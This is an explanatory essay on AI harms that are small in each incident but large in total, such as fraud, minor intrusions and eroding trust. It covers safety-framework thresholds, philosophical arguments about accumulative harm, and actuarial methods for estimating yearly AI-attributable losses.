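# AI harms that are small one by one and large in total, and whether safety frameworks assess them

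## What a per-incident threshold is and which harms fall below it

Artificial intelligence can cause harm in one large event, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, or in many small ones, such as phone scams that each cost a household a few thousand dollars. Developers have published safety rules for their most advanced AI systems since late 2023, and some legislatures have followed with laws. Many of these rules address the large events. They set a limit in deaths, injuries or money, and they do not apply to a harm below that limit, however often it recurs.

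### Frameworks, safety cases and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced models and what it does when it finds them. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes the usual structure as an "if-then" rule. If tests show that a model has reached a named capability, the developer adds safeguards before releasing it or withholds it. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra had reached the level it calls Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model therefore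 needed stronger safeguards.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), describes two ways to build one against misuse. The developer can use capability tests to argue that the model is unable to do the harmful thing. If it can't, it can have testers attack the safeguards and use the results to argue that they hold. OpenAI also lists safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

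A safety case has to specify which harms the system must be safe from. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes DeepMind's safety case for not formally defining "severe harm". The outside reviewers would have expected specific patient outcomes in a medical safety case and a scale of injuries in an automotive one. They found a partial definition in Shah and colleagues, who leave the exact threshold open but state that "any harm that happens regularly is not a severe harm". By that definition, a fraud that criminals commit ten thousand times a day is not severe, because it happens so often. Shah and colleagues call other harms important too, but they say severe harms need a different approach from most others because developers cannot wait for one to happen before deciding how to prevent it.

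A per-incident threshold is the number of deaths or injuries, or the amount of financial loss, that one event must reach before a rule applies. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. OpenAI uses nearly the same threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements. The threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars, but OpenAI does not say there that one event must cause all of that harm. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. Sub-threshold harm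 is harm from one event that is too small to meet such a threshold.

There is a decent argument for a high threshold. The Frontier Model Forum points out that extreme harms may occur suddenly and irreversibly, with little warning, and that this justifies unusual measures such as stopping a release. A wave of fraud, by contrast, gives a company warning and time to react, because victims complain and banks keep records. But the warning is useful only if someone tracks the total harm, and a per-incident threshold gives no one a reason to. Developers with a high threshold may still address harms below it. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many lesser harms, but a company can close fraudsters' accounts one at a time without adding up the harm from all the frauds.

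### Four choices behind a total

Aggregate harm is the total harm from many events or uses in a stated population over a stated period. Nobody can observe it directly, so somebody has to decide which events to count together, over what period, in which population, and against what baseline for comparison.

An invented example shows how much these decisions matter. Gangs in one country phone people with cloned voices, posing as relatives in trouble, and in one year 400,000 people lose $3,000 each. We can compare the total, $1.2 billion, with a limit of $1 billion, changing one choice at a time.

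| Choice changed | What the total covers | Total | Against a $1 billion limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All cloned-voice frauds, one year, whole country, compared with no fraud at all | $1.2 billion | Above |
| Events | Only the frauds of the largest gang, with 90,000 victims | $270 million | Below |
| Period | Three months instead of a year | $300 million | Below |
| Population | One province, home to a third of the victims | $400 million | Below |
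| Baseline | Losses beyond the $750 million that the gangs would have taken with ordinary calls | $450 million | Below |

The victims and their losses are the same in every row. Measuring over a longer period can also bring a total back up. Over three years, the $450 million in the last row becomes $1.35 billion. If a rule is applied to each fraud separately, the loss is always $3,000.

The choice of baseline matters most when estimating how much harm is due to AI. The $450 million is the share of the invented total that would not have happened without AI. It depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's ability to do something compared with the tools they would otherwise use. Developers disagree about which tools those are. Some compare a new model with the tools available at a fixed date, as OpenAI does when it uses 2021 as the baseline for help with biological weapons.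 Others compare it with whatever is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this second approach allows "risk creep", in which each model adds only a little to what its predecessors made possible, passes its assessment, and becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raised losses by 5 percent, no single release would look alarming, but losses would end up 63 percent higher.

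Real figures vary just as widely. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite two figures for the cost of cybercrime. The first is the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024, across 859,532 complaints, or roughly $19,000 per complaint. The second is an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Both could be correct, because the larger figure covers the whole world, rests partly on surveys of victims, and includes the cost of defending and repairing systems, while the smaller one counts only what victims reported to one American agency. Neither figure separates crimes that involved AI from crimes that did not.

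Anterola and colleagues then estimate how much harm a very capable model would add each year if anyone could use it through a public service. Their estimate is $67.9 billion, about 73 percent of it from phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money), fraudulent business email and common malicious software. They compare this with California's $1 billion threshold, but caution that the threshold applies to a single incident and that most of their total comes from low-value events far below it. The comparison is probably the clearest illustration of the gap between counting harm per incident and counting it in total. It is weak evidence of the gap's size, because the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions and they describe the predominance of small events as a modelling choice.

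### Money, breaches and trust

Fraud is the simplest form of aggregate harm, a sum of separate losses. Analysts measure it in money or in numbers of victims. One household's loss does not change another's, so it makes sense to add them. The difficulties are practical. Many victims never report their losses, some get their money back, and distress cannot be measured in money. Better records would reduce most of these problems.

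The total harm from many small security breaches is harder to calculate. Investigators can count intrusions, accounts taken over, machines infected, records stolen or hours of lost service, and can estimate the cost of repairs, but the damage isn't proportional to these counts. A thief may never use a stolen password, or may use it to get into a hospital's network and lock its files for ransom. Anterola and colleagues point out that password theft often enables extortion against companies, so adding the cost of thefts to the cost of ransoms may count some of the harm twice. They add the categories anyway to keep their model easy to follow, and say that a mature version would trace how one crime leads to another.

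The third form is the erosion of something people share, such as trust in information. Researchers measure its level instead of adding up individual harms. For example, they measure the percentage of people who say they trust the news, or how well people tell true reports from false ones. The harm is often a standing condition, meaning that it continues across a large population with no clear start, end or single event.

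Adding up the effects of single incidents does not give the total change in such a level. Suppose an experiment found that reading one fabricated article lowers a person's trust in the news by a tenth of a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Simple addition would imply that a reader of 2,000 such articles loses 200 points, twice the length of the scale. The effect of one article therefore has to depend on the others. Later articles may have less effect, corrections may undo part of the damage, or repetition may for a while increase the effect of each article. Trust can also fall in people who have never seen a fabricated article. Someone who only hears that fakes are common may start to doubt genuine recordings, without having experienced any incident that could be counted.

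Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make a similar case about chatbots' influence on individual users. They write that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures". A claim can gain credibility through repetition, a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the system, and the same replies in a different order can have different results. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule. Over months, the exchange could help the person think again or make other views harder to consider, and no reviewer could tell which from a single answer.

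Li and colleagues add that anyone who wants to measure such a change must choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and the size of variation that counts as meaningful. Averages can also mislead. They cite research in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being in some adolescents, worse in others, and little or no difference in the rest. Establishing cause is even harder, because a user who grows isolated while talking to an assistant may be isolated because of it, may have turned to it because they were already isolated, or both. Li and colleagues present all this as mechanisms to investigate and do not claim that repeated AI use has had these effects.

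California's threshold counts deaths, serious injuries and property damage. A ten-point fall in public trust would count toward it only if someone could trace one of those harms both to the fall and to a single incident.

### Long attacks and slow collapses

An attack that a criminal carries out in many small steps is a single incident rather than aggregate harm, though the two can look alike, especially in a monitoring system's record of one innocuous request after another. British researchers, whose work Anterola and colleagues use, test models on a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. Every necessary step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. An attack with ten steps, each 90 percent likely to work once the previous ones have worked, succeeds about 35 percent of the time, whereas ten separate frauds with the same odds produce nine victims on average. A defender can stop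 the whole attack by blocking one necessary step, but has to block each fraud separately. Because the attack does its damage as one event, a per-incident threshold can cover it if that damage is large enough.

Small harms might also lead to the collapse of a society. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a scenario in which AI-driven disruptions erode institutions, markets and social trust until a triggering event causes irreversible collapse. Writers call this accumulative risk, a term they also use for other risks that build up through many small harms instead of one decisive event. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the small harms matter mainly because of what they lead to. Harms that stay diffuse also matter in their own right, as when a country loses billions to fraud every year but remains stable. A claim about a yearly total, unlike a forecast of collapse, doesn't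 require evidence that the disruptions reinforce one another or that there is a point of no return, so a reader who finds the collapse far-fetched can still accept the total.

### The two questions

The first question is how large the yearly totals of fraud and small intrusions are, how far trust in information has fallen, and how much of each is attributable to AI. The answer depends on evidence and may well differ between the three. The second question is whether any safety framework or law requires someone to assess these harms in total. Such an assessment needs a measure with its events, period, population and baseline stated, and someone who has to act when it gets worse. Closing accounts or investigating complaints one by one would not be enough.

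## Philosophical arguments about many small harms

Anyone who sets a per-incident threshold assumes that events can be judged one at a time. Moral philosophers have questioned this since at least the 1970s. They mostly use invented cases, because they can then keep the total harm the same and change only how people cause it.

### Stolen beans and harmless torturers

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined a common excuse in his essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his best-known example, a hundred bandits come to a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a plate of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one plate, he leaves one villager without a meal. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, the bandits still leave with all 10,000 beans and the villagers still go hungry, but each bandit can say that he took only one bean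 from each villager, which nobody would miss.

Glover thinks the excuse fails. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the essay, explains his reasoning. Some outcomes have a sharp boundary, as an election does at the vote that gives one candidate a majority. Others, such as air pollution, get worse in steps usually too small to measure. For these, Glover proposes a "principle of divisibility", which counts each act as a fraction of a measurable harm and not as zero. The measurable harm here is a lost lunch. Each bandit takes a hundred beans in all, so each has done one lunch's worth of harm, however many plates the beans came from.

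Glover also warns of a "size illusion", in which someone correctly says that a donation will make no significant difference to a famine, then wrongly concludes that it will make no significant difference to anyone. A high threshold can lead to the same mistake. A $3,000 fraud is negligible next to $1 billion, but not to the family that lost the money. Most frauds are like the bandits who each take a whole plate, in that the victims are clearly worse off, but a per-incident threshold still excludes every one of these frauds.

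Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gave a harder version of the case. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim's switch still turns a thousand times, so the victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

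Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as he used to, and he gives two possible explanations. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. If so, each torturer adds a little to the pain of a thousand people, and in total he causes as much suffering as he used to inflict on one. The second is Parfit's claim that someone can act wrongly without harming anybody, if the act belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

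Parfit uses a case about relief to argue that pain can get worse without the person noticing. A thousand helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and a thousand thirsty men will share the water equally. Once a hundred helpers have poured, each man's share is a tenth of a pint. The next pint adds a thousandth of a pint to each share, which no man can notice. If an unnoticeable difference is no difference, the 101st pint relieves nobody's thirst, nor does the 102nd, and so on up to the last. It would follow, absurdly, that a full pint relieves a man's thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does.

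Parfit still prefers the group explanation because of another case. One morning only one torturer comes to work, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button once. Many people think he does nothing wrong, since his act has no noticeable effect and belongs to no harmful set. Parfit is inclined to disagree. But if those people are right, adding up tiny effects can't explain why the thousand torturers act wrongly, whereas the group explanation still can.

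Parfit suggests that people overlook such harms because common-sense morality works best in small communities, where anyone who did great harm usually gave someone clear grounds for complaint. Once one person's acts can slightly affect millions, a lack of complaints is no longer good evidence that nothing is wrong. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, took up his argument after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak. She noted that, besides the deaths and illnesses, many people had suffered slight harms that they allegedly could not perceive, and she asked whether anyone may ignore acts with such effects.

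### What each contributor adds

Parfit warns against dividing a total equally among the people involved. Suppose four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth person joins them, equal division credits him with saving twenty lives. But the miners would have lived without him, and he could have saved ten other people elsewhere. Parfit says we should judge what someone contributed by asking what would have happened if they had acted differently. Glover's equal division gives the right answer for the bandits only because the villagers would have eaten every bean the bandits take.

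The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If criminals used AI in a quarter of a country's frauds, AI could still have caused much less than a quarter of the losses, because some of those criminals would have succeeded without it.

Asking what would have happened without a contribution can also mislead when each contributor asks separately. In another of Parfit's cases, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Given what the other did, neither made a difference, but together they killed him. Two developers that release equally capable models are in a similar position if each compares its model against a market that includes the other's. Each can report that its model adds nothing to fraud, even if losses would have been much lower with neither model released.

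Parfit defines the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. When one developer releases a model and a second follows, the group includes both if the second would have released anyway, but just the first developer if the second released only because the first had. A company can't determine which case applies by comparing itself with the market.

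Parfit blames the torturers provided that each knows what they are doing together. Measuring the total harm doesn't depend on that condition, because a government can add up a year's losses without first deciding whether a developer, a criminal or a careless bank is at fault.

### Accumulative harm and the harm principle

Unlike Parfit, legislators must decide when the state may restrict what people do. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, a traditional liberal answer, allows the state to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Applied to one act at a time, the principle seems to protect any act that does no harm by itself.

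Joel Feinberg took up this difficulty in *Harm to Others* (1984). He used the term accumulative harm for harm that many people's acts cause together, although each act is harmless or nearly harmless on its own. Pollution is the standard example. The exhaust of a million cars can make people ill even though one car's exhaust does no detectable damage. A ban on all driving would be too disruptive, and it would be arbitrary to punish only the driver whose exhaust happened to take the air past a dangerous level. Feinberg's solution is for legislators to decide how much total pollution is tolerable and divide it among polluters through licences and limits, so that a polluter does wrong by exceeding its allowance.

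Regulators who follow Feinberg need to estimate the total before they can set a limit for any one source, but they can apply a per-incident threshold without that estimate.

Andrew Kernohan argued in *Accumulative Harms and the Interpretation of the Harm Principle* (1993) that the harm principle should cover harm that people cause together. If it covered only harm that a person causes alone, it would give the state no ground for controlling most pollution, a result that few liberals accept. In *Liberalism, Equality, and Cultural Oppression* (1998), he extended the argument to culture. Many expressions of contempt for a group may together damage its members' sense of their own worth, even if no single remark does.

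This extension is more disputable than the argument about pollution, because the acts are speech and the damage is harder to measure. The same two problems arise with false or misleading AI-generated content, much of which is legal. They don't arise with fraud, where every case is already a crime against an identifiable victim and a government can act without a new reading of the harm principle.

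### Whether one act must tip the balance

Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that whenever many acts together do harm, at least one of them makes a difference. Often, he argues, most of the acts change nothing and one triggers a large harm. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most purchases have no effect on the farm, but one in 25 causes it to raise and slaughter 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold since his last order has a 1 in 25 chance of harming 25 chickens, so the expected harm of her purchase is one chicken's suffering. In general, if *n* similar acts together cause a harm *B*, the expected harm of each is *B*/*n*.

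Pain seems different, because it rises gradually. Kagan considers a version of Parfit's torture machine with a thousand switches and one victim. Before anyone flips a switch, the victim says he is in no pain, and after the thousandth he says he is in agony. His answer could not have changed if no switch had changed how he felt, so at least one switch must have affected his pain, though perhaps very slightly. For example, it might have made him report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten.

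Kagan's calculation assumes that the customer doesn't know how close sales are to the next reorder. If she knows that the butcher reorders at multiples of 25 and that 66 other people will buy chickens today, she knows that her purchase will change nothing. Critics say that real people often know something of this kind. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues against Kagan's and others' appeal to expected consequences. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a commentary on a survey article by the philosopher Julia Nefsky, describes a point that Nefsky takes from Budolfson. Supply chains have buffers, and someone who knows about them may have good reason to think that sales are far from any point at which one more would matter. The expected harm of a purchase could then be much lower than the average harm per purchase.

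Nefsky also challenged Kagan's argument about pain in a 2011 reply. She argued that the boundary between being in pain and not being in pain may be blurred, with a range of states in which the victim could reasonably say either that he is in pain or that he is not. His answer has to change somewhere in that range, but he need not feel any different when it does. Nefsky (2016), on the philosophy blog *Featured Philosop-her*, maintains that some acts with no chance of making a difference can still help to bring about the result. The dispute remains open, and Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion is wrong.

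A rule that judges events one at a time would miss the harm whether Kagan or Nefsky is right, so a regulator does not have to wait for philosophers to settle the dispute. If Kagan is right, each act has an expected harm, but when *n* is in the millions it will be far below any per-incident threshold. The regulator has to add the expected harms to recover *B*. If Nefsky is right, adding also fails in some cases, because every act makes a difference of zero and the sum is zero even though the harm is real. The regulator then has to measure the outcome directly.

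Small computer intrusions look like Kagan's triggering cases. Most stolen passwords may lead to nothing, while a few let a gang shut down a hospital. Suppose one stolen password in 10,000 leads to a shutdown that costs $5 million. A million thefts would then cause $500 million of damage, an average of $500 per theft, but no single shutdown would come close to California's $1 billion limit. Falling trust in the news may be closer to Nefsky's cases, since perhaps no single article turns a trusting reader into a distrustful one.

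### Applying the arguments to AI

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar, applied ideas like Feinberg's to AI in *Beyond the individual: governing AI's societal harm* (2021). She distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm wrongfully sets back one person's interests, as when a face-recognition system leads the police to the wrong man. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to the members of a group, as when the system misidentifies people with darker skin more often. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, such as equality, democracy or the rule of law, and goes beyond the sum of the harms to individuals. Even someone the system has never scanned has an interest in living under a police force that treats people equally.

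In these terms, a yearly total of fraud losses is a collective harm, while the erosion of trust in information is a societal harm. Smuha points out that laws that rely on victims to complain deal poorly with societal harm, because people may not know that a system has affected them, and each person's harm may be too small to support a legal claim. She looks to environmental law for remedies, including public monitoring and a right to bring a case without proving personal harm.

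Kasirzadeh makes the stronger claim that small disruptions could end in irreversible collapse. She contrasts this accumulative existential risk with decisive existential risk, in which an event such as a superintelligent system taking over the world destroys humanity or permanently cripples it. The disruptions in her accumulative scenario include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights. The scenario has the structure of a triggering case, because society would once have survived the final shock.

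That claim requires more than a large yearly total of fraud. The disruptions must also weaken the same institutions, and those institutions must fail faster than people can repair them. If Kasirzadeh is right, even a policy that deals only with catastrophes has reason to track small harms, because they contribute to a catastrophe.

Li and colleagues argued in October 2026 that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of an AI system's replies is not enough evidence that the system is safe for sustained use. They define "trajectory neglect" as underestimating harms that depend on a history of AI use because safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents.

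They caution that repeated use is not in itself harmful. An assistant may leave someone more confident or better able to manage a difficult task, and research on AI companions found short-lived reductions in loneliness after use. The evidence of harm they cite is mixed. In one experiment, using an overly agreeable chatbot for three weeks affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. A four-week trial assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use and found no significant effects from the assignments. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but heavier use may not have been the cause, because the researchers did not assign the amount of use. Trajectory neglect is therefore a good reason to run longer studies, though it gives only weak grounds for expecting a particular result.

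### Whether catastrophes should come first

A defender of high thresholds can accept most of this and still argue that developers should concentrate on catastrophes and leave fraud to the police and the banks, because safety teams have few people and little time before a release. A bank can refund a fraud victim and learn from the case, but nobody can undo an engineered pandemic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise concentrates on severe harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

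The objection is right about which harms to work on first. A policy of waiting, measuring and correcting makes sense for harms that people can repair, but not for harms that would leave nobody able to correct anything. Li and colleagues don't dispute this, and they don't rank accumulative harms above existential threats or claim that the two are equally severe.

The reasoning that makes remote catastrophes worth preventing also applies to frequent small harms. Parfit argues that a nuclear engineer may not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, because the size of the stakes roughly cancels out the smallness of the chance. He then imagines that every component in every reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With enough components and reactors, a catastrophe would soon happen. He concludes that we should take a tiny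 chance seriously when the stakes are very high or when people run it very many times, and he says much the same about tiny effects on very large numbers of people. Anyone who justifies work on pandemics by multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss should, to be consistent, also multiply small losses by the number of people who suffer them.

Setting priorities also requires a rough idea of how large the harms are. Human extinction would clearly be worse than fraud, so the objection holds for the most extreme risks even without an estimate of fraud losses. It is much weaker for a threshold of $1 billion, because a single country's yearly fraud losses can be larger than that. If a law treats a one-off loss of $1 billion as catastrophic, a recurring loss of the same size isn't too small for it to cover.

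Li and colleagues acknowledge that long studies are expensive and may delay useful products, and that looking for harmful patterns can require access to people's private conversations. They propose matching the amount of evidence to the use, so that a tool for one isolated task would need far less study than a personal adviser that people consult for years. For fraud, a rough yearly estimate with a range that reflects the uncertainty might be enough to start with, and a developer could contribute to it without reading every conversation. A public agency could also take on the work, provided that it follows through and developers share what they know about misuse. Limited attention justifies spending less on these harms and assessing them later, but not leaving them out of every assessment.

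## Calculating yearly totals and their uncertainty

Insurers must estimate the cost of a year's claims before the year begins so that their premiums will cover them. The standard method, the frequency-severity model, estimates the total from the number of losses and the size of each one. The same method can estimate the yearly cost of fraud or computer intrusions. Unlike a per-incident threshold, it accounts for how many incidents occur.

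### The frequency-severity model

Let *N* be the number of losses in a year and *X* the size of a single loss. The yearly total *S* is the sum of the *N* losses. If the size of a loss has nothing to do with how many there are, the average total is the average number of losses times their average size:

E[*S*] = E[*N*] × E[*X*]

Here E stands for an average over all the ways the year could go. To say how far the actual total is likely to be from that average, an insurer needs an assumption about how losses arise. A common one is that they occur independently of one another at a steady rate, which gives *N* what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. The variance of the total, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, is then

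Var(*S*) = E[*N*] × E[*X*²]

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a rough measure of how far a typical year differs from the average. Because the formula squares each loss, one loss of $1 million adds a thousand times as much variance as a thousand losses of $1,000.

A per-incident threshold of *L* dollars concerns the chance that at least one event in the year costs more than *L*, which for Poisson losses is 1 − exp(−E[*N*] × P(*X* > *L*)). A limit of *L* on aggregate harm concerns the chance that the year's total, *S*, is more than *L*. The second chance is always at least as high as the first, because the total can't be smaller than the largest loss in it. The second can be close to 100 percent even when the first is close to zero.

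### A rare disaster and a million frauds

The two harms in this example are invented. Harm A is a cyberattack on a power grid, with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year and a cost of $100 billion if it does. Harm B is about a million phone frauds a year, with an average loss of $5,000. The standard deviation of these losses is $20,000, because most victims lose little and a few lose their savings. For Harm B, E[*X*²] is 5,000² + 20,000², or 425 million. Multiplying by a million losses and taking the square root gives a standard deviation for the yearly total of about $21 million.

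| | Harm A: a rare grid attack | Harm B: a million frauds |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly total | $1 billion | $5 billion |
| Standard deviation of the yearly total | About $10 billion | About $21 million |
| Chance that one event costs more than $1 billion | About 1 percent | Practically zero |
| Chance that the year's total is more than $1 billion | About 1 percent | Practically 100 percent |

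Harm B costs five times as much as Harm A in an average year. But a threshold of $1 billion per incident includes Harm A and practically never Harm B, because hardly any household has $1 billion to lose to phone fraud.

Harm A deserves more attention than its average alone would justify. A country can plan for a steady loss of $5 billion a year, but a sudden loss of $100 billion could bankrupt insurers and leave hospitals without power. Insurers charge more for a volatile risk than for a steady one with the same average.

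### Losses with a common cause

A standard deviation of $21 million is less than half a percent of Harm B's total. Real totals are never that predictable. The figure is so small because the calculation assumes the frauds occur independently.

Suppose instead that all the gangs depend on one widely used AI model. In nine years out of ten, the developer's safeguards work fairly well and there are 600,000 frauds. In the tenth year the safeguards fail and there are 4.6 million. The average is still a million frauds and $5 billion a year, but the total is about $3 billion in an ordinary year and $23 billion in a bad one. The standard deviation rises to $6 billion, almost 300 times what it was.

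In general, if a shared cause multiplies the rate of all losses by a random factor *M* with an average of 1, the variance becomes

Var(*S*) = E[*N*] × E[*X*²] + (E[*N*] × E[*X*])² × Var(*M*)

When there are many independent losses, the unusually high and low ones largely cancel out. The added term remains because every loss moves in the same direction. With exactly a million losses, even a correlation of 0.01 between any two of them would raise the standard deviation of the total to about $2 billion.

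The per-incident threshold does not apply even in the $23 billion year, because the average victim still loses $5,000. It would apply only if someone counted the safeguards' failure as a single incident with 4.6 million victims.

Poor data can widen the range just as much. If analysts can't tell whether the average loss is $3,000 or $7,000, the total for a million victims could be $3 billion or $7 billion, and a larger number of victims wouldn't make the estimate any more precise. Poor data is probably the larger problem in practice, and only better records can reduce it.

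### Calculating the AI-attributable share

The $5 billion in Harm B is the cost of all the frauds, including those that would have happened without AI. To separate the two, let *a* be the number of attempts in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *l* the loss per success. A subscript 0 marks the values the same year would have had without AI, and a subscript 1 marks the values when criminals have AI. Let *d* be the fraction of losses that AI-based defence prevents, for example by spotting suspicious payments. Then

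AI-attributable harm = *a*₁ × *p*₁ × *l*₁ × (1 − *d*) − *a*₀ × *p*₀ × *l*₀

Dividing this by the actual total gives the AI-attributable share. These invented figures produce the total of Harm B:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 million | 25 million |
| Chance of success | 4 percent | 5 percent |
| Loss per success | $4,000 | $5,000 |
| Losses before AI-based defence | $3.2 billion | $6.25 billion |
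| Losses that AI-based defence prevents | None | $1.25 billion |
| Yearly total | $3.2 billion | $5 billion |

The harm attributable to AI is $1.8 billion, or 36 percent of the total. The number of attempts, the success rate and the loss per success each rise by 25 percent, and because these increases multiply, losses before defence nearly double. Almost two-thirds of the harm would have happened without AI, even if criminals used it in every one of these frauds.

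This formula is easy to misapply. Recorded losses already exclude the fraud that banks' AI systems prevented, so subtracting that amount from them would count it twice. The baseline is not the same as last year's losses, because fraud might have grown this year for reasons other than AI. If some criminals switched from burglary to AI-assisted fraud, the harm from the burglaries they no longer commit should also be subtracted from the harm of the extra fraud.

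Experiments can measure how much AI changes a single message's chance of success, and crime statistics give a partial record of actual losses. Nobody can observe what losses would have been in the same year without AI, so that baseline is always an estimate.

### Models of AI-enabled cybercrime

The research organization SaferAI and its collaborators made one of the first systematic attempts to estimate these quantities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. For each kind, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success to get an expected yearly loss in dollars.

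An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so AI that helps a little with each step can help a lot overall. In the earlier example of a ten-step attack, raising each step's chance of success from 90 to 95 percent raises the whole attack's chance of success from 35 to 60 percent.

Murray and colleagues estimated the baseline from published data and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. They relied on judgement for the effect of AI, asking how each number in the calculation would change if criminals had an AI system able to solve particular problems from two cybersecurity tests. Nine human experts answered for one kind of attack, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight kinds, the researchers had a language model play five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible ones. A computer simulation then combined the estimates and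 their ranges.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) explains that such work has to begin with expert judgement because many AI risks have no historical record to calculate from. The American nuclear regulator has used expert estimates for the same purpose.

With the AI systems available in October 2025, the expected yearly loss was above the baseline for seven of the nine attacks and below it for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The language model's answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease seems to be an artefact of the model often giving narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the rare large values and lowered the average. For AI capable of solving all the test problems, the estimates were again significantly higher. AI systems have become much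 better at hacking since the study, so the estimates for October 2025 are out of date.

The AI of October 2025 produced the largest increase for the least sophisticated attacker, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 who tricks small firms or regional banks into sending invoice payments to the wrong account. Murray and colleagues cite two real cases of this kind, which cost $470,000 and $2.8 million. Neither would meet a per-incident threshold of $1 billion, but their method counts such attacks in full because it multiplies the damage from one attack by the number of attacks in a year.

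This result is also among the least well supported in the study. Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, which matters most in phishing, and the language model produced the estimates for this attack. For the one attack that both human experts and the language model estimated, the experts expected a much larger increase, sometimes more than ten times as large. The true effect on phishing could be well above the published estimate, but one comparison on a different kind of attack can't establish that.

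The study also leaves two factors out of the AI-attributable share, and both omissions raise its estimates. It does not model improvements in defence, and it assumes that criminals can use all of an AI system's capabilities, as if developers had no safeguards.

The nine estimates also do not add up to a national or global total. Murray and colleagues made each scenario narrow so that experts could judge it, and they say that covering more of cybercrime would take many more models. All nine scenarios concern attacks on organizations, so they exclude the cloned-voice call to a family. The estimate by Anterola and colleagues combines several categories, but its inputs are illustrative.

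Murray and colleagues give a range for the average yearly loss, not the chance that a particular year's loss will exceed a limit. They say damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that very rare, very large losses make up much of the average, and that their method does not model the tail separately. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

### A survey of experts

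*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader but much rougher estimate that covers fraud, cyberattacks and false information together. It surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts rated the severity of only those of the 24 risks they knew about. Ninety-three claimed expertise in fraud and 71 in false information.

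Each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm according to how likely each level was. On its results page, MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey, gives the question as how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" the risk over the next five years. Experts were to assume that governments and organizations took no new measures against AI risks. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which matter most here:

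| Level | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Under $10,000 | None, or moderately offensive |
| 2. Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or false stories that affect thousands |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | Harassment or incitement to violence that affects thousands |
| 4. Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Large coordinated attacks, such as nationwide disinformation |
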